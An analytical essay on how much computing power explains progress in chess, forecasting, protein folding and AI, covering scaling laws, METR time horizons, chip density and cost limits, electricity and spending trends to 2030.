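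| One hundredth | −484 | 0.06 | 6 percent |
| One tenth | −242 | 0.25 | 20 percent |
| Equal | 0 | 1 | 50 percent |
| Ten times | +242 | 4 | 80 percent |
| A hundred times | +484 | 16 | 94 percent |

Every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of rating points, which is the linear improvement that Thompson and colleagues describe. It also multiplies the odds by four, so the odds grow in proportion to computing power raised to the exponent 0.605, an ordinary power law of the kind economists assume. The expected score rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again, so a team trying to beat one particular champion gains the most from extra computing when the match is nearly even.

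Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a straight line on a chart of Elo against the logarithm of computing power means that the odds of winning follow a power law in computing power. The paper also fits power laws to the Elo rating itself and gets an exponent of only 0.05. That number means little, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 from every player's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged but would roughly double the exponent for a program rated 2,000.

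The claim holds up better for weather, where a degree is a natural unit and zero error has an obvious meaning. Even there, a power law fits almost as well as a straight line, with an R² of 92 percent for the power law and 94 for the line. For Go, the power law fits better, with 63 percent against 49. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the power-law figures refer to variation in the logarithm of performance, but they give little reason to rule out either shape. The data do support the paper's practical warning that anyone who wants another third of a degree or another 242 Elo points should expect to need several times the computing, and several times the money if computing stops getting cheaper.

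### Computing power or the passage of time

Two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate even if neither affects the other. Suppose that faster hardware adds a steady 20 Elo points a year to chess programs and better software adds a steady 18, while computing power grows by 38 percent a year, its actual average in chess. A regression on computing power alone would then show a gain of 271 Elo points for each tenfold increase, with an R² of 100 percent. Only 143 of those points would come from hardware, but the regression attributes to computing power the effects of everything else that improved at the same time.

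Thompson and colleagues checked for this by testing whether programs that gained a lot of computing power over their predecessors also gained a lot of skill. A shared trend over time cannot produce that relationship by itself.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase, from levels | Gain per tenfold increase, from changes | R², from changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 93 Elo points | 3 percent |
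| Go | 246 Elo points | 209 Elo points | 24 percent |
| Three-day forecasts | 0.33 °F | 0.21 °F | 37 percent |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 points | 22 points | 18 percent |

The gains shrink in all four of these fields, and in chess almost nothing remains of the 88 percent. In protein folding the gain rises slightly, from 6.7 points to 7.5, but this figure is based on only four changes between systems. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, the effect is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper argues that this test is too strict because it requires an immediate effect, while programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. That seems right, and errors in individual ratings also matter much more when comparing neighbouring programs than when comparing 1957 with 2019. But the test removes most of the support for the claim that computing "explains" 49 to 94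 percent of progress.

The paper's better evidence that computing causes improvement comes from experiments by the people who run these systems. Before NOAA buys a machine twice as fast, it can run the forecast for twice the usual time and see whether the result is more accurate. The designers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, expected about 200 Elo points from a tenfold increase in speed. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such machines, presumably because they saw a benefit. This evidence makes it very likely that computing helps, but it does not show how much of the historical improvement came from computing. The paper partly acknowledges this in its conclusion, which credits computing together with the changes in algorithms needed to exploit it.

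The chess regression uses the number of positions a program examines per second as its measure of computing power, and that number depends partly on software. A program that spends longer judging each position, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did, therefore counts as using less computing, even if it runs on much faster hardware.

### Protein folding and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In a regular contest called CASP, research groups predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences, and the organisers compare the predictions with laboratory measurements and score them from 0 to 100.

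Thompson and colleagues found usable computing figures for only five systems in about 200 papers from these contests. Two of the five are AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, neural networks from DeepMind that learned from known protein structures. The computing figure for the first AlphaFold is a guess, set at four times that of a similar published system. Between 2015 and AlphaFold 2, the score rose from 65 to 92 and the computing grew 29,000-fold. At the trend's rate of 6.7 points per tenfold increase, that much computing should have added 30 points, close to the actual 27, so AlphaFold 2 appears to fit the trend. With only five points, however, a system at the far end of the range largely determines the trend line.

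The paper's appendix contains a cleaner test, in which Rosetta@home, a project that uses volunteers' idle computers, ran the same prediction program with different amounts of computing. The text reports gains of 3 to 8 percent for ten times the computing, but the regression results give 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. The other statistics in the same table fit the smaller values.

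For the hardest proteins, ten times the computing raised an existing program's score by 0.3 points, while the comparison of five different systems shows a gain of 6.7 points for the same increase. The computing was used somewhat differently, since Rosetta@home tried more candidate shapes and DeepMind used much of its computing for training. Still, the most natural reading is that AlphaFold's design made a large amount of computing worthwhile. Rosetta's gain per tenfold increase was so small that no plausible number of volunteers could have raised its score to 92.

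### A modern chess program on an old computer

One can measure what software contributes by running a new program on old hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) did this for Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016. Hippke played about 10,000 matches between Stockfish and slower versions of itself, with older programs for calibration, and converted each speed into the year in which a personal computer could have reached it. Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 million instructions per second. A 100-megahertz Intel 486 from 1994 could run about 70 million.

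Deep Blue needed 480 special-purpose chess chips to reach a similar level three years later, and examined 200 million positions a second. Stockfish running on a 1999 Pentium III examines about 127,000 a second. Much of the difference lies in which positions the program examines. If a program can safely ignore five of ten possible moves at each turn, looking six turns ahead requires examining 5^6, or 15,625, positions instead of a million, which is 98 percent fewer.

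A year later, Hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using more direct data: measurements of how many positions Stockfish examines on real processors, rather than conversions from general speed ratings. The estimated year in which a computer running Stockfish could have matched Kasparov moved from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary chess programs reached that level on personal computers only around 2006, so better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing. The 1994 date, which Thompson and colleagues repeat, is probably too early.

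Hippke's experiment also shows how more computing improves a single unchanged program. As the number of positions per move rose from 4,300 to 17.5 million, the program's rating rose from 1903 to 3302, an average of 387 Elo points for each tenfold increase. The gain from a tenfold increase fell from about 900 points near the bottom of the range to only about 80 near the top. The top figure is rough, since those matches had only 100 games each and can easily be off by 20 points, but a similar experiment with another program, Houdini 3, also showed the gains flattening. So the returns in chess diminish even on the Elo scale. The steady 242 points in the historical data come from a succession of programs, each written for the hardware of its day.

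Software and hardware are also hard to separate because each makes the other more useful. On the slowest machines in Hippke's tests, Stockfish lost much of its advantage over old programs. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s Pentium, and larger networks might not run on such a machine. Stockfish's developers test each change in thousands of fast games. Without cheap computing, they could not have found many of the improvements that now make it play so well on an old computer.

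### Scaling laws for neural networks

AI researchers can vary the amount of computing deliberately, so they don't have to rely on historical data. They train many networks of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but nobody can predict text perfectly.

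In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted such a law to more than 400 training runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights in the network and D the number of tokens in its training text. The first term is the part of the loss that no amount of training would remove. The second shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as it reads more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, because each weight takes part in roughly six operations for every token.

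Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. That took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10^23 operations. The formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

With ten times the computing, a developer could make both the network and the text √10, or about 3.16, times as large. The second term would fall to 0.056 and the third to 0.118, for a loss of 1.86. The typical probability of the correct token, e^(−loss), would rise from 14.4 to 15.5 percent. Another factor of ten would bring the loss to 1.81. Each tenfold increase removes about 29 percent of the remaining loss that training can reduce, so a hundredfold increase removes half.

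These steps look tiny, which raises the same question of scale as chess did. A small gain per token can decide whether a long output works, because a sentence of twenty tokens is right only if every token is, and a proof or a program may contain thousands. The law does not predict the loss at which a model will be able to do a particular task, and its constants are estimates for one type of network and one collection of text. A scaling law mainly gives developers some confidence, before they pay for a very large training run, that the loss will fall about as far as the formula predicts.

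### Where the growth in training compute comes from

Developers have acted on that confidence by using more computing to train their models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the number of operations used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a range of fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. LineShine would need seven years to perform that many operations at its Linpack speed, though it would be faster at the lower precision that AI training allows.

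The total computation in a training run is the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimated a separate trend for each of these three factors, using the models with the largest training runs since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 2.0 |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.3 |
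| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 1.6 |

Faster chips (1.41-fold a year), larger numbers of chips (1.69-fold) and longer training runs (1.53-fold) together give 3.6-fold growth a year. This is a little below the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly for these models, because developers do not always publish all three numbers. Measured in doublings, faster chips supplied about a quarter of the growth, longer runs a third and larger numbers of chips the remaining two fifths. Training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, whereas faster chips alone would have increased it about eightfold if developers had kept using the same number for the same time.

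Prices lead to a similar conclusion. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth. So about three quarters of the doublings came from higher spending and the rest from cheaper computing.

Longer runs are the easiest of the three factors to overlook. They need no new chips, but a developer who trains for too long will finish with a model based on outdated methods. Epoch AI notes that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster.

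### Better algorithms in AI

Neural networks have also gained from better methods, as chess programs did. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given loss in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, better methods have the same effect as multiplying computing by 2.8 each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, that would be equivalent to a 14-fold annual increase in computing with unchanged methods.

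The newest figures, estimated by Epoch AI in 2026, are for the price of using models. The price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips account for a factor of only about 1.5, so other causes must account for a factor of at least 6. These include better training, smaller models that match larger ones, and competition between sellers. Because competition also lowers prices, the remaining factor is only an indirect measure of progress in algorithms.

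The range from 9 to 900 shows how little a single number for algorithmic progress can mean. Ho's estimate of eight months has a similar weakness, because it is based on the assumption that a better method saves the same fraction of computing at every scale. Stockfish saved much more on a fast computer than on a very slow one, and there is no obvious reason to expect methods for training neural networks to behave more simply.

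### The length of task that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. An AI system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the AI will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works, and AI systems usually finish several times faster than people.

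The curve has the same form as the Elo formula. If h is the horizon and t is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how quickly success declines with length. Suppose that h is 2 hours and b is 1. The system then succeeds at 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models at the time, reached about 110 minutes. The essay *METR Time Horizons* used METR's revised estimates for 2026 and put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended the tests to much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving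 rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

| Quantity | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|
| Speed of each chip used for training, since 2018 | 24 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 21 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 9 |
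| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5.2 |
| METR's time horizon, since 2024 | 3.6 |

In the 21 months it takes for a dollar to buy twice as much chip performance, the horizon grows about 55-fold at this pace.

The growth would again look different on another scale. In the formula for the curve, the odds of success depend on the ratio h/t, just as the odds in chess depend on a difference in Elo. If b is 1, each doubling of the horizon adds 120 Elo points. Exponential growth in the horizon is therefore equivalent to linear growth in a rating. Epoch AI's index of AI ability, which combines many tests, has grown linearly since late 2024, by 14 points a year.

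The units may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have made progress look too fast while models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, but o3 had already passed it in 2025, so it cannot explain the pace since.

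METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimate of any one horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's most skilled people did the longest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and the doubling time would change too, but this possible bias remains untested.

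Horizons are much shorter on real work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from general test scores with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Some of the gap may come from the conversion, and some from work tasks that nobody could have completed. But METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with all the instructions supplied and a result that a computer can check.

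### Why hardware cannot explain METR's trend

Training compute grows fivefold a year and the horizon tenfold. If training compute alone set the horizon, each tenfold increase in compute would have to lengthen it 27-fold. Under the older trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, the factor would be 5.5. Something other than the amount of compute must have changed between the two trends.

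Growth in hardware slowed while growth in the horizon sped up. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Over roughly the same period, growth in the horizon rose from about threefold a year to tenfold. Epoch AI's index also rose more than twice as fast for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, as for other models.

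Reasoning models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked this way and where developers have deliberately focused. METR's November tests fit the same pattern. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same models, trained on the same chips, had improved much more at work that could be checked automatically.

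Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing, so hardware is part of the explanation. But it began as a small share of training budgets, so developers could expand it much faster than the budgets themselves. The essay *METR Time Horizons* therefore argued that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning had become a sizeable share of spending.

AI systems have also begun to speed up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this very well, because Anthropic redacted most of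 the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

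## What limits further hardware growth

The computing used to train leading AI models grows fivefold a year, but no law of nature guarantees that this can continue. Moore's law held for half a century because companies planned around it and spent heavily to keep up with it. Some other sources of growth have run out. Clock rates stalled when Dennard scaling ended around 2005, and AI chips already calculate with 4-bit numbers, so designers can gain little more by using shorter ones. Further growth has to come from smaller transistors, better designs, more silicon, more electricity and more money.

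### Smaller transistors

For decades, each new manufacturing process reduced the smallest dimension on a chip by 30 percent and so doubled density, according to the economist Flamm. The newest processes increase density far less. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, started volume production of its N2 process in late 2025. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* reports that N2 fits 15 percent more transistors into the same area than its predecessor, N3E, or up to 20 percent more on a chip with only logic.

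The table shows the company's plans to 2029, mostly from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

| Process | Volume production | Gain in density | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | late 2025 | 15 percent | N3E |
| A16 | 2027 | 7 to 10 percent | N2P, an improved N2 |
| A14 | 2028 | 20 percent | N2 |
| A13 | 2029 | 6 percent | A14 |
| A12 | 2029 | not published | A16 |

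The A16 date is a little uncertain. The *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026), from the VLSI Symposium chip conference, gives the last quarter of 2026. TSMC says the process will be ready by then but that its customers' schedules point to 2027.

A14 and A13 together will raise density by a factor of 1.20 × 1.06, or 1.27, about three and a half years after N2. The doubling time is

T = 3.5 × ln 2 / ln 1.27 = 10 years,

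compared with an average of 2.7 years from the Intel 4004 to Nvidia's Rubin. The name A14 stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres, but like earlier process names it is only a label.

New processes also arrive less often. TSMC started volume production at 5 nanometres in 2020 and at 3 nanometres in 2022, then took about three more years to reach N2. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in July that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process like A14, build the factories and reach high volume, according to TrendForce (2026).

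Chipmakers can still print finer lines with a newer type of projection machine called High-NA EUV, which Intel plans to start using in 2027 or 2028. TSMC plans to do without it until at least 2029, and one of its executives, Kevin Zhang, called the machines "very, very expensive". For now, cost seems to hold TSMC back more than any physical barrier.

### Memory cells that stopped shrinking

Cache is a bigger problem than the average figures suggest. TSMC's standard six-transistor memory cell has had an area of about 0.021 square micrometres since 2020. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the cell was exactly the same size in N3E as in the 5-nanometre process, although logic had kept shrinking.

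The cell's design makes it hard to shrink. Two of its transistors connect the ring of inverters to the wires outside. They must be weak enough that reading the cell does not flip it, but strong enough to overpower the ring when the processor writes a new bit. Very small transistors also vary more from one another at random, and a cache has hundreds of millions of cells, so even a rare mismatch ruins some of them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* quotes Daryl Seitzer of the design-software company Synopsys on the conflict between reading and writing and on random variation.

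Suppose logic and cache each cover half of a chip. If logic density doubles while cache cells stay the same size, the same circuits need 75 percent of the original area. Overall density rises by only a third, and cache now takes up two thirds of the chip.

TSMC's N2 process kept the old SRAM cell but stored about 10 percent more bits per square millimetre. Lapedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that TSMC reduced the circuits around the cells and reached 38.1 megabits, or about 40 million bits, per square millimetre. If cells filled the whole area, a square millimetre would hold 47.6 million bits, so reducing the surrounding circuits further can add at most another 19 percent.

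TSMC's A14 process should bring a smaller SRAM cell after eight years with almost no improvement. 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026) gives the planned area as below 0.017 square micrometres. TSMC claims a density of 48 megabits per square millimetre, 1.28 times that of N2P, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026). At the average rate over those eight years, including this improvement, halving the cell's area would take about 26 years.

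### New shapes and stacked chips

Chipmakers argue that new transistor shapes and stacking can continue the trend. In TSMC's N2 process, the gate surrounds thin horizontal sheets of silicon and controls the current better than a gate that lies on top. TSMC's A16 process moves the power supply wires to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room on the front for signal wires.

Researchers are also working on stacking an n-type transistor directly on a p-type one. Every inverter and NAND gate uses equal numbers of the two, so stacking them could nearly halve the area of logic. That would save as much area as ten years of progress at the current pace, but manufacturers could repeat the gain only if they can keep adding layers.

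Whole dies can be stacked too. IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026) says that A14 will allow stacked dies to connect at points 4.5 micrometres apart. That spacing allows (1,000 / 4.5)², or about 49,000, connections per square millimetre. A designer can then put the cache on a separate die above or below the logic. Since cache has hardly shrunk with newer processes, the cache die can use an older, cheaper process with little loss of density.

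Stacking dies will probably keep transistor counts rising. But two dies need twice as much processed silicon as one, so the cost per transistor does not fall as it does when transistors shrink. Heat from both dies also has to leave through the same surface. If each die produces as much heat as before, the power per square millimetre doubles, and air cooling was already at its limit with single dies in 2005. Flash memory can have hundreds of layers partly because very few of its cells are active at any moment.

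### The cost per transistor

The cost of making a transistor used to fall by 20 to 30 percent a year, by Flamm's estimate. At 25 percent a year, it falls by about 94 percent in a decade. There is fairly good evidence that this decline ended long ago. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind Shah of Google showed at a 2023 chip conference that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at 28 nanometres, a process TSMC introduced in 2011. Until then, each generation had cut the cost by about 30 percent.

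Zvi Or-Bach had made the same claim in 2014, but he runs a company that develops stacked chips, so he had a commercial reason to say that ordinary shrinking was no longer economical. Google, by contrast, buys chips and would benefit from cheaper transistors.

The evidence for rising costs is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. In a conference talk reported by Cadence, another design-software company, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM traced all the early graphs of rising costs to one consultancy's model. Intel said at the time that its costs were on track, but manufacturers keep the cost of a wafer secret, so outsiders could not check. The consultancy Creative Strategies now argues in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that the cost per transistor, previously flat, rises with the N2 and A16 manufacturing processes.

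The density figures make that plausible. The cost per transistor is the cost of a wafer divided by the number of transistors on its working chips. If a new process fits 20 percent more transistors on each wafer, the saving disappears once the wafer costs 20 percent more. IT之家 reports that wafer prices could rise by as much as 20 percent in 2027 alone, though some of that increase may reflect strong demand for AI chips rather than higher production costs.

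The speed of AI chips per dollar has kept rising each year. Transistors are no longer getting much cheaper, so most of that gain must come from using them better, for instance in arithmetic units for numbers with fewer bits.

### More researchers for each doubling

Even the steady doubling of the past took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The data are for transistors per chip, so they include growth in chip size as well as density.

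They define research productivity as

growth rate / effective number of researchers.

They used a constant growth rate of 35 percent a year, which corresponds to a doubling every two years. They estimated the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment, then dividing by the average income of American men with a university degree. If that income is $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million counts as 100 researchers, even if half of the money goes on equipment. The estimated number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Because the growth rate stayed constant, productivity fell by the same factor, halving about every ten years.

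The result depends on which companies' spending is included. Many of them also do unrelated research, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of the companies' research concerned semiconductors.

| Research included | Fall in research productivity, 1971 to 2014 |
|---|---|
| Narrow estimate, weighted by semiconductor patents | 8-fold |
| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| Broad estimate, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold |
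| Intel alone | 347-fold |

The Intel figure means little because it mainly reflects Intel's own growth. In 1971 Intel was a small new company that did 0.4 percent of the industry's research.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, that the original paper's conclusion follows from its definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that one idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. This is a good objection to the original paper's title, and Bloom and colleagues themselves write that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be more accurate. That question is also more useful for judging whether the doubling can continue.

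Guzey and colleagues also calculate how the 18-fold increase in researchers could be reduced to no increase. They start from the narrow estimate of 8, halve it because semiconductors have gained uses other than processors, and divide by another 4 because the most talented people may have moved to software. Both adjustments are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues say they do not believe the number of researchers stayed constant. Still, their calculation shows that the true factor could be well below 18. But if talented people have left the industry, a chip company still has to pay for more researchers to get the next doubling, so only part of the criticism matters for a forecast.

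Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending rose, but firms' growth declined after adjusting for their patents. This is compatible with the chip result, since a company can patent as many inventions as before while each one adds less to transistor density.

Research spending that has to double every ten years is affordable if sales grow faster than that, as they have during the AI boom. But density now grows much more slowly than in the period Bloom and colleagues studied. If density doubles every 10 years instead of every 2.7, research productivity would have fallen by almost another factor of four, even with constant research effort.

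### Electricity for the largest machines

LineShine draws 42 megawatts, and the largest AI sites draw far more. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips in early 2025, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so the 100,000 chips it opened with in August 2024 needed about 150 megawatts. Since then, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That pace gives a 16-fold increase by December 2026. If energy efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, as it did in leading AI supercomputers up to 2025, the largest site now draws about 1.2 gigawatts, nearly thirty times as much as LineShine.

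In 2025 Epoch AI projected that, if trends in AI supercomputers continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. That power draw is more than 200 times LineShine's and nearly twice the 5 gigawatts that Epoch AI has estimated for all American AI data centres.

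The main obstacle would be building power stations and transmission lines as fast as data centres. The price of electricity matters less. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 9 gigawatts cost about $8 billion a year, while $200 billion of hardware that lasts five years costs $40 billion a year. Paying twice the usual price for power would therefore raise the total by only about a sixth. Epoch AI estimates that a training run in 2030 could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts from a local power supply, or 2 to 45 if it is spread over several regions, according to a summary by The Decoder. The 9-gigawatt machine would therefore probably have to be several sites linked by a fast network.

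### Landauer's limit

Better efficiency would ease the shortage, and physics leaves a lot of room for it. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated the least energy that erasing a bit must turn into heat. Before the erasure, the bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 in either case. Halving the number of possible states reduces the memory's entropy by k × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature T that takes heat of at least

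E = k × T × ln 2.

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

LineShine uses 1.9 × 10^−11 joules per operation, nearly 7 billion times as much. But one operation erases many bits. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes about 2,800 one-bit products, and an ordinary gate loses information at almost every step. When an AND gate outputs 0, for example, you cannot tell from the output which of three possible inputs produced it. If an operation erases 10,000 bits, which is only a rough guess, it needs at least 2.9 × 10^−17 joules, and LineShine uses about 670,000 times that.

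A switch that used only Landauer's minimum energy, kT × ln 2, would also be useless, because random heat would keep flipping it. The chance that heat carries a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half at Landauer's minimum. A chip with 100 billion switches that each work a billion times a second performs about 3 × 10^27 switching operations a year. Limiting errors to about one a year requires a barrier of ln(3 × 10^27) × kT, or about 63 kT, which is 91 times Landauer's minimum.

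With this allowance, LineShine is about 7,400 times above the limit. Efficiency would have to double 13 times to close the gap, which would take about thirty years at the recent supercomputer pace of one doubling every 2.29 years. New processes alone improve efficiency much more slowly, so designers have to provide the rest of the gains. A14 should use 25 to 30 percent less power than N2 at the same speed, which amounts to a doubling of efficiency about every six years.

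Practical limits will probably matter much sooner than Landauer's limit. Charging one millimetre of wire on a chip to one volt takes about 70 million times as much energy as Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. Engineers can reduce this energy by lowering the voltage, which leakage makes difficult, or by moving data shorter distances. In theory, circuits that never erase information could use less than Landauer's minimum, but commercial computers do not work that way.

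### How long budgets can keep doubling

Companies can compensate for slow technical progress by buying more hardware. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65 percent more than in the second quarter, and the total computing power shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI. Computing power per chip therefore rose by only about 21 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the larger number of chips accounted for more than 70 percent of the increase.

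Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, so spending on the chips must grow about 1.68-fold (2.5 / 1.49). If performance per dollar grew only 1.2-fold a year, buyers could keep sales of computing power growing 2.5-fold by raising their spending 2.08-fold a year, and the slowdown would not appear in a chart of those sales.

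Spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. The AI developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending grows fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. At Anthropic's rate of growth, $40 billion would reach that total in

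t = ln(30,000 / 40) / ln 4 = 6.62 / 1.39 = 4.8 years.

It would pass 1 percent of US output, $300 billion, in less than a year and a half.

Total spending on AI computing is much larger but grows more slowly. If it starts at $600 billion a year and grows 1.68-fold annually, it would reach a tenth of US output in 3.1 years and all of it in 7.5. Halving the starting figure would delay each date by only 1.3 years, and allowing for economic growth would add less than a year.

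Investors would stop well before that, unless AI had made the economy grow much faster. If spending then grew by 3 percent a year, in line with the economy, and performance per dollar kept growing 1.49-fold a year, the computing power sold annually would grow 1.53-fold a year. It would rise about 8-fold in five years, compared with nearly 100-fold at the current pace.

### The outlook to 2030

Epoch AI has made the best-developed case for continued growth. Its 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether electricity, chip production, training data and the "latency wall" would allow training compute to keep growing about fourfold a year. The latency wall is the delay that remains when each step of training has to wait for the one before. According to The Decoder, the report concluded that a developer could train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by the end of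 the decade. Power and chip production were the tightest constraints. The chip bottleneck was high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins memory to processors, rather than transistors. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found that growth would probably continue in computing, investment, data, hardware and energy.

The forecast has held up so far, since training compute has grown fivefold a year rather than fourfold. There is also enough hardware for much larger training runs. If the world's 15 million H100 equivalents ran at 40 percent of their peak for a year, they would do about 2 × 10^29 operations, nearly 400 times as many as the largest known training run.

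But most of those chips are already used for other work. Epoch AI estimates that AI's electricity use in 2025 was split roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users. In May 2026 it warned that demand from users seemed to be growing much faster than supply. A developer that uses its chips for a larger training run has fewer left for paying customers.

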